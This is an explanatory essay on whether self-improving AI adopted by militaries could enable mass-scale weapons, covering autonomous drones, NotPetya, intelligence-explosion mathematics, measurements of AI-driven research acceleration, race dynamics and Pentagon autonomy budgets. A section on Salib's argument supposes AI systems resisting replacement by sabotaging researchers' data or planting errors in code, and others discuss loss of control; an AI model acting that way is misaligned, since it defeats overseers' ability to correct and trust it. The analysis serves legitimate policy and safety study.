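# Self-improving AI in military hands and the risk of mass-scale weapons

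## The argument, its premises and its history

Armed forces have used computers to aim and steer weapons since the middle of the twentieth century. Since the 2010s they have also been buying software that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A growing literature in AI safety and security studies treats this as a possible source of catastrophe, because the new software improves quickly and has begun to help with its own improvement. The most alarming scenarios are machines that hunt chosen individuals anywhere on earth and attacks that cut the power to whole cities. Neither has happened on that scale, but hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016, and a UN panel reported in 2021 that drones in Libya had hunted retreating fighters, perhaps with no pilot in control.

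Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems improve fast, and increasingly through their own work.
2. Militaries pay for these systems, adopt them and turn them to attack.
3. The resulting abilities are enough to target individuals anywhere, or to disable a city's grid.
4. Some state, some faction or some system outside anyone's control would use them in that way.
5. Deterrence, law and other restraints would not prevent it.

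Anyone who accepts all five premises should expect that a handful of people, or an AI acting on no one's behalf, will eventually do the kind of harm that once required an army.

### Software that learns and software that follows rules

Most current AI is based on deep learning. A deep-learning system is a layered network of simple arithmetic units. Its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless until training adjusts them. In one training method, engineers give the network examples with known answers, such as aerial photographs with every truck labeled. A procedure measures the error in each output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network can find trucks in photographs it was not trained on.

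A reinforcement learning system learns by trying actions, often in a simulator, rather than from answers supplied to it. It earns a numerical reward for good results, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the reward. In 2020, a system of this type beat a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the appeal of deep learning is that it turns ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

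A language model is a deep-learning network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training with rewards makes it good at answering questions and writing programs. By itself it only produces text, but ordinary software can turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The software gives the model a goal, runs the command the model writes in response, and returns the result so that the model can write the next command. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or exhausts its budget. Such an agent can search a computer network for weaknesses. It can also run experiments on another AI model, which connects agents to the first premise.

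Older weapon software follows rules that engineers wrote. Homing torpedoes in the Second World War steered towards sound. For decades, ship-defence guns have fired at incoming objects that meet set criteria for speed and heading. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It attacks radar transmitters whose exact positions were unknown at launch, and it was the main weapon of its type in service until about 2015, according to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

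The torpedo, the gun and the Harpy can all operate as autonomous weapons in the usual sense, meaning that once activated they select and attack targets without further human action. None of them has to learn anything. Autonomy and learning are separate properties, and confusing them has had diplomatic consequences. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that the British government classed any weapon following identifiable rules as merely "automated". Under that definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons and give up almost nothing, because most of what other countries call autonomous did not count.

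Machine learning widens the range of targets a weapon can recognise, because it is easy to write a rule that identifies a radar beam but hard to write one for a face or a tank half under a tree. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries and find that their targets have spread from radars to armoured vehicles and, according to some manufacturers' specifications, to individual people. However, nobody can tell how a trained network will behave by reading its weights. Russell told the Lords that researchers had altered images imperceptibly until a classifier mistook a school bus for an ostrich, and had put markings on a plastic turtle that made another classifier label it a rifle. Learning also changes how weapons are upgraded, since a better set of weights can be sent as a file to every weapon able to run it.

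### From Good's machine to the literature on an AI race

The oldest part of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on German codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This last step assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach faster than the remaining improvements get harder, which Good's short passage does not establish. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes Good's condition on the benefits, which was that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make only if it were "docile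 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Recursive self-improvement was a thought experiment for half a century. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic "until recently". In his judgement, AI companies are starting to pursue it, and it is now plausible because today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods.

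Meanwhile, American defence planners asked narrower questions. During the Cold War, analysts at RAND, a research institute close to the US Air Force, forecast long-range trends in automation, and others discussed using AI in the command of nuclear forces. The Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s aimed to achieve full machine intelligence in ten years for $1 billion, but failed. A more modest program, DART, planned and scheduled logistics during the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA claimed that this single application had repaid thirty years of its investment in AI, though Maas and colleagues qualify this claim with "allegedly". Ambitions grew again with deep learning. In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in a study for the US intelligence agencies' research funder, judged AI's potential as a national-security technology to be on a par with that of nuclear weapons and aircraft.

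By then researchers had begun to object. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* was made public at an AI conference in July 2015 and has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. It covered armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signatories judged such weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and predicted an arms race if any major military power pushed ahead. They warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap, require no rare materials and soon reach the black market.

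Six months later Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, used the same rifle to make a different point. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but they need a million soldiers to carry them and something like a nation-state to support those soldiers. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. Russell called a weapon scalable if its user can increase its impact just by having more of it. The letter had used the rifle to show how widely autonomous weapons could spread, whereas Russell used it to show how few people would be needed to use them. A weapon can have one of these properties without the other, as nuclear warheads do, and much of the alarm about drones comes from the thought that they might have both.

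More recent writers have applied Good's idea to the military. In an early and sweeping version, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger predicted that self-improving AI and national defence would merge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first builder of vastly superhuman AI to gain power over everyone else. The extinction camp agrees about the technology's power but expects the builder to lose control of it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without making any country's weapons unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: losing it, starting a war over it, and losing control of the AI. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas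 must still go through procurement and production before they change anything.

### What makes a weapon mass-scale

Russell's point can be made exact. A mass-scale weapon is a weapon with which a few people can harm very many, because added targets need hardly any added people. For any attack,

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of targets, *p* the chance of success against each and *h* the harm that each success does. Better sensors and aim raise *p*, but a probability stops at 1. If each target is one person, *h* stops at one death. Only *N* has room to grow by factors of a thousand or a million. With ordinary weapons *N* rises roughly in step with the number of people who take part in the attack. The test is whether *N* can grow without more of them. Money and metal may still grow with it, and so may a fixed workforce have laboured for years beforehand; neither affects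 the result.

People matter more than money in this test because relying on people limits what an attacker can do. *N* is small for a human operator, who, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), can control only one drone, decides at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. To recruit ten thousand operators for a massacre, an attacker would have to find that many people who will agree to it and keep quiet.

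A nuclear bomb passes the test if each inhabitant of a city counts as a target, although its users cannot choose which inhabitants it kills. Twelve men flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, where at least 140,000 people died, and a bomb with ten times the yield would not have needed ten times the crew. The project that built the bomb employed more than 100,000 people, but that number did not depend on the population of the target city.

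A single piloted drone is not a mass-scale weapon, however deadly it is. If a better camera raises the pilot's success rate from half of all flights to nine in ten, expected harm less than doubles, and attacking a thousand people at once still takes about a thousand pilots. Such drones have caused enormous casualties in Ukraine, but with the support of an army.

NotPetya qualifies as a mass-scale weapon against companies. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers hid this destructive program in an update to a Ukrainian accounting package. It then spread from machine to machine on its own and wrecked computers in dozens of countries, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The attackers needed no extra staff for each additional victim. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The harm, *h*, was lost data and lost business, and investigators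 have not tied any deaths to the attack with certainty. NotPetya was also badly aimed, since it reached Russian firms too. It contained no machine learning, so a mass-scale weapon does not require AI.

On paper, a million cheap autonomous drones would qualify as a mass-scale weapon. Maas and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If each drone costs $100 and half of them fail, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million, or $40 million if that figure is doubled to cover delivery. Estimates of the cost of a single North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. In testimony to the Lords, Russell imagined a unit price close to that of a landmine, about £6, and a user who could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity.

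*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarming as "not yet a fully mature class of technology". Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, reports a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, which is well beyond one pilot per aircraft but still far short of a million. The World Economic Forum (2022) noted that full autonomy then required a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across, to carry the processor and its power supply, though special-purpose chips could shrink that to a few centimetres and let a million fit in a shipping container. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), calculate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Their calculation is correct, since at their figure of 16 cubic centimetres each the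 drones would occupy roughly 130,000 cubic metres. But Maas and colleagues doubt that drones so small could do much beyond reconnaissance, given the limits on their power, range and payload.

Maas and colleagues also doubted that there would be enough attack drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy some 2,000 of them in the following decade, and compared it with the about five million consumer drones sold in 2020. That forecast proved too low. By 2024 Ukraine was producing more than a million small drones a year, most of them for human pilots. Delivery remains a problem because people have to move, charge and launch the drones. Unless that work is automated as well, more drones will require more people.

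Expected harm also doesn't show how much the outcome can vary when many weapons are identical copies. If a million drones each have an independent, even chance of success, about half a million will succeed every time. If they all share one weakness, a single method of jamming may stop all of them on one day and none on another, even though the average is the same. The second case is both more hopeful and more frightening for a defender, and software tends to produce it because it is copied exactly.

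Mass-scale weapons are a different category from "weapons of mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission gave the latter phrase its standard diplomatic meaning, covering atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. American criminal law also includes ordinary bombs, so prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction after home-made devices killed three people. In everyday speech the phrase means anything that can kill thousands at once, and Russell applies it to drones in roughly that sense. A mustard-gas shell is a weapon of mass destruction in law but fails the mass-scale test, because firing more shells takes more gunners. NotPetya passes that test but is not a weapon of mass destruction in law. Mass-scale weapons are also not necessarily globally catastrophic,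 a description Maas and colleagues reserve for events that kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They consider drone swarms unlikely to reach that threshold soon, though swarms might one day kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did.

### If one premise fails

The argument rests on five premises, and doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. But not every conclusion depends on all five premises. NotPetya shows that a mass-scale attack can happen without the first premise being true, so a false premise would defeat only some of the conclusions.

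The first premise, that AI can improve itself, already has some support. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) lists models that create their own training data and learn to grade their own performance. Yet *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds no unrestricted autonomous self-improvement in present systems. If AI progress stalls, or AI never becomes more than an assistant to its makers, the prospect of a sudden lead that would let one state overpower all others largely disappears. A weaker conclusion survives that doesn't depend on superhuman ability, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues have stated it best: ordinary, imperfect autonomous weapons lower the number of soldiers an attacker expects to lose, which makes it politically easier to start a war. Wars may then become more frequent, even if each one kills fewer civilians.

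Militaries might also be too slow to use what the laboratories produce. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, including cultural inertia, bureaucratic process, industrial weakness and the demands of testing. If these bottlenecks persist, state-sized drone fleets are a more distant prospect. Small groups could still convert civilian products into weapons, but Russell conceded to the Lords that autonomy brings no particular advantage at small scale, because human pilots do the job better. Most of the remaining danger would then come from malware, since it can be produced without a factory.

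The argument depends most on the third premise, which combines two claims. Finding one person in a foreign city and shutting down that city's electricity are unrelated technical problems, and either could be feasible without the other. If neither is feasible, the mass-scale conclusion fails, though states could still frighten one another. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even those using superintelligent AI. They reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike can still make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

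The owners of mass-scale weapons might all choose not to use them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Owners could still coerce others, since a threat can work without an attack. The nuclear precedent also depends on the number of owners being small. If five holders of a weapon each have a 1% chance of using it in a given year, independently, the chance that at least one uses it is about 5%. With a hundred holders, it is 63%. The fourth premise concerns the most reckless owner, so the open letter's prediction of cheap weapons on the black market is more relevant to it than any judgement about the intentions of great powers.

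Finally, restraints may work. Maas and colleagues point out that governments and campaigners have slowed or limited blinding lasers, radiological weapons and some nuclear programmes, often more than people expected at the time. Effective restraint would make attacks rare while it lasted, but the capability would remain. It may also protect people unevenly. Russell thinks it is futile to try to contain the software for anti-personnel weapons, so his case for a treaty depends on detecting the manufacture of weapons by the million, which he thinks is feasible. An attack on a power grid by software alone would need no weapons factory for inspectors to detect.

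## What self-improvement means and how far it has come

Self-improvement is any process by which an AI system's own output or experience makes it or its successor more capable. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections meets this definition, and so would Good's ultraintelligent machine. People who disagree about the first premise often mean different processes, of which there are at least four.

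### Four processes under one word

The most common process is retraining on data gathered in use. A company releases a system, records how it performs and trains the next version on the cases the old one got wrong. Tesla does this with its driving software. Customers' cars send back video, including clips in which the driver overrode the software, and Tesla retrains its network on this video and sends the new weights to the cars. Progress depends on new cases, and informative mistakes become rarer as the software improves. The software in a car doesn't change between updates. Similarly, a weapon's maker could retrain its software constantly while the weapon learned nothing in the field.

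Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, needs no outside data. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules of chess and a network with random weights. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search then looked ahead along the promising lines and found better moves than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played against itself in this way, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. A better network made the next search stronger. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. The method worked because the rules of chess score every game instantly and without error. The training improved only its chess, and AlphaZero never altered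 the learning procedure that DeepMind's engineers had written.

AI can also write code and run experiments for its successor. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each variant, and the model builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one heavily used piece of training code for its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. People still chose the target, wrote the test and trained the model.

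The last process is full recursive self-improvement, in which each better system is also better at making the next one and no people take part. No such system exists. Conitzer tried a small version of it as an ordinary user. With a single prompt, he asked a commercial model to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tested several, with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the one that trained it, partly because so little computing power was available, and repeating the process would produce weaker and weaker models.

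Conitzer also found it unclear what counts as self-improvement. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, his working group had to ask whether the term still applies if people supply the hardware and approve each step. He doubts that such approval would mean much, since experienced judges may already defer to a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and a far more capable system would be harder to contradict.

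### The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

Good's intelligence explosion happens only if AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Let *C* stand for capability, measured as the computing power that engineers would need to train an equally good model using the methods of some fixed earlier year. Suppose that research speed rises in proportion to *C* to the power *p*, and that the effort needed for each further 1% gain rises in proportion to *C* to the power *q*. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *C* to the power *p* − *q*. Multiplying by *C* gives the absolute growth:

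growth of *C* per month = *k* × *C*^*a*, where *a* = 1 + *p* − *q*.

The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *a* sets the shape of the curve. Under this formula, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *a*) times as long as the one before.

- If *a* is below one, doublings take longer and longer. At *a* = 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Capability keeps rising, but there is no explosion.
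- If *a* is exactly one, every doubling takes the same time. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *a* is above one, doublings speed up. At *a* = 2, each takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before that date. Until then, it describes very fast change. Suppose that the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build and that each later generation arrives faster by a factor *s*. The total time for endless generations is

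*T* = 12 + 12/*s* + 12/*s*² + …

Multiplying every term by *s* gives *sT* = 12*s* + *T*, so *T* = 12*s*/(*s* − 1). For *s* = 2, *T* is 24 months. For *s* = 1.1, it is 132 months, or eleven years. An explosion in the mathematical sense can therefore last through several elections.

The result also requires every stage of the work to shrink. Suppose instead that three of the first twelve months go to a training run, during which the chips process the data, and that cleverer researchers cannot shorten it. Only the other nine months shrink. With *s* = 2, the totals are:

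| Generations completed | Months if every stage shrinks | Months if the training run always takes three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| 10 | just under 24 | 48 |
| 34 | just under 24 | 120 |

With the fixed run, each generation takes at least three months, so an infinite number of generations would take infinite time and the 24-month limit disappears. Growth can still be fast, since capability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. The three-month minimum is also partly a choice, because a company can shorten the run by using more chips or training a smaller model.

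Experiments also need chips, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought who takes the prospect of an explosion seriously, told Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to it. He worries, though, that AI could find ways around the limit, for instance by designing experiments that need less computing. Theory alone cannot settle the value of *a*, so the AI companies' measurements also matter.

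### What OpenAI's agents can do

In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the earlier of its two accounts of agents in its own research. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

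These figures measure activity more than progress. A day of an agent's time may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's. Researchers each ran a record number of experiments, but they also had more chips. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

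In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

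Even if agents instantly did the work that takes up 46% of working time, research would go only about 1.85 times as fast while people needed as long as before for the other 54%. The speedup is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of working time that falls to zero, so here it is 1/0.54. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve. The code that it made 23% faster took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so the whole run became just 1% shorter.

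OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how much of researchers' total time agents could save. It covers only tasks of one length that researchers had chosen to delegate, and they presumably keep the work that agents do badly. It excludes longer projects, meetings, decisions about what to try and waiting for chips, and somebody has to check the agents' work. If delegated tasks of two to four hours filled 30% of a researcher's week, removing 46% of that time would save about 14% of the week and speed up the researcher's work by a factor of at most 1.16.

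The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Once code takes almost no effort to write, a team can test ten ideas in place of one, and some of the extra ideas will succeed. Measuring progress directly is therefore more useful than counting completed tasks.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

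The published part rests on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can therefore roughly check the trend, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

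Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithms advance faster, they must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress follows the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Using a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, Cotra gets 4 to 9 for labour, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easy ideas are used up sooner.

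A tenfold speed-up of labour is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. By the bottleneck formula, it would require eliminating 90% of researchers' working time. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than OpenAI's, its staff may have reorganised their work around agents, or the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation implies only about a threefold speed-up in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

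A doubled pace also doesn't show that *a* is above one, because a company could move to a higher *k* and then grow exponentially at the new rate. The sign of an explosion would be a pace that keeps rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. These numbers would fit that pattern if both were right, but two uncertain numbers are only weak evidence of a trend.

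### Forecasts of automated research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

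Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolates the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Another extrapolates the speed-ups that staff report, and a third the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. Several of the methods draw on Anthropic's data, so they are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues say METR's heavily redacted assessment was the biggest single influence on their change of mind.

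The forecasts have also moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

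Sceptics' forecasts have been no more accurate. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that builds training data for automated software engineering, told Transformer in 2025 that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own. Agents now do such tasks routinely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but anyone planning around it should allow for an error of several years.

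### Starting because a rival might

A government or company that thinks recursive self-improvement is dangerous may still start it because it fears that a rival will. Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players. Starting the process gives a player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get zero.

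Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so a player gains by starting whenever *r* is below one. But when *r* exceeds one half, both players would be better off if neither started. At *r* = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. At *r* = 3/4, both still start, but each loses 1/2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. At *r* = 3/2, neither starts, because a player who started would harm itself.

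The incentives change if a second process adds no risk, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. At *r* = 3/2, a player whose rival has started then loses 3/2 by holding back but only 1/2 by joining in. If the rival holds back, the player does best to hold back too. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Each might light candles only because, if the house is that flammable, the other's candles would burn it down anyway.

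In this second version, starting always yields 1 − *r*, while holding back yields zero if the rival also holds back and −*r* if not. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than 1/*r*. The worse both sides believe the danger to be, the less they need to trust each other. At *r* = 3/2, a player needs to be more than 67% confident that the rival will hold back, but at *r* = 10, just over 10% is enough.

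Military rivalry raises the threshold. Conitzer gives no value to a rival's success and writes that a positive or negative value would not change his argument. That is true if the loss from a rival's success is the same whatever a side does itself. But armed forces mainly fear being the side that held back. If a side that holds back while its rival starts suffers an extra loss of 1, the confidence needed at *r* = 3/2 rises from 67% to 80%. The players may also disagree about *r*. A player that believes *r* is 1/4 will start whatever the other thinks, so the more optimistic player decides for both.

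### Whether an AI would improve itself

Good assumed that a sufficiently capable machine would use its ability to build a better one. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that it would have good reason not to. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. The alignment problem is that people do not know how to make sure a more capable AI pursues the goals they intend. A machine that built its own successor would face the same problem, and a successor with different goals might take the machine's resources or destroy it.

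Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal, because bending always brought the reward. It trains a stronger successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but competes with its maker for metal. Experimenters have seen goals drift in this way. In one test, a system rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests.

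What happens next depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising the danger, building a better system, and aligning that system. Salib considers all six orders and expects the easiest ability to come first. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI able to improve itself would therefore understand why it should wait, and progress would level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs might find it easier than people do to cooperate in holding back, for example by showing one another their code.

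Salib's argument does not cover tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, a large gap that he acknowledges in a note. Current practice looks much more like the use of such tools. At OpenAI, people set the priorities and decide whether to train or release a model. An agent that fixes a training run may have no lasting goal for a successor to threaten. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, since the models there didn't get to decide, but it suggests that AI can speed up its own replacement without facing the choice he describes.

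Salib's reasoning applies best to an AI that pursues long-term goals outside human control. Even then it is only partly reassuring, because a system that expects people to replace it anyway gains little by waiting. He suggests that such systems might protect themselves by corrupting researchers' data or planting errors in their code. Sabotage of this kind in a military laboratory would itself be a loss of control.

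### From general ability to skill at weapons

Rapid general progress in AI would affect some weapons much sooner than others. METR measured gains on well-specified tasks, where a computer can quickly check the answer. Finding a flaw in software is such a task, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Better programming ability therefore carries over almost directly to hacking, and evaluators already measure how fast AI's hacking skill doubles.

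Recognising one person from a moving drone, in rain and under jamming, is much harder to practise. Transformer cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that the need for real-world data will limit how fast AI progresses. Davidson replies that this limit may not hold for AI research, because AI companies both build the models and produce the data about how research is done. A weapons maker still has to fly prototypes, crash some of them and repeat the tests when the enemy changes tactics. Simulators reduce the number of test flights only to the extent that they resemble the battlefield.

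The bottleneck formula applies here too. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, two for design and eight for prototypes, tests, contracts and factories. An AI that designed it instantly would save only two years. But an army that already owned a million drones with adequate sensors and processors could install better software in days.

The mildest outcome Conitzer describes is an AI that hacks and proves theorems far more easily than today's AI but acts on the physical world only through existing equipment. A more extreme one is an AI that controls factories full of robots and builds more factories. Faster research alone makes the mild outcome more likely, but the extreme one also requires machines, materials and energy. In a post Conitzer quotes, Anthropic similarly expects no immediate change in industrial production from recursive improvement alone. Until AI can run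 such factories, even an AI that is brilliant at designing weapons will depend on people to supply the airframes and explosives.

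## Military money and who builds the systems

Armed forces have a great deal of money to spend on airframes, explosives and the chips used to improve AI. The second premise is that they pay for AI, adopt it and use it to attack. People who accept that premise often add a stronger claim, that military budgets drive AI's improvement. American budget documents support the premise better than the stronger claim. Most of the new money would buy drones and equipment, while private companies pay for most of the computing used for frontier models.

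### Requests, appropriations and spending

US military spending has four stages. The president requests a sum, Congress appropriates a sum that may differ, officials obligate it by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays the bills. Headlines usually quote the requested sum, which nobody is committed to spending. Fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. It sought $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for drones and other remotely operated aircraft. Only $1.2 billion, about 9%, was for the software that makes the machines work together. Officials spread the money across 348 budget lines, which makes the total hard to track (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across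 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

The request for 2027 is far larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, gives a total of $1,450 billion, including $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". All of the $102.5 billion is one-time money that Congress would have to approve through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Over half would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests and develops drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the group's request at $54.6 billion, up from the $225.9 million it received in 2026. Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the regular budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion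 for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the group's increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme.

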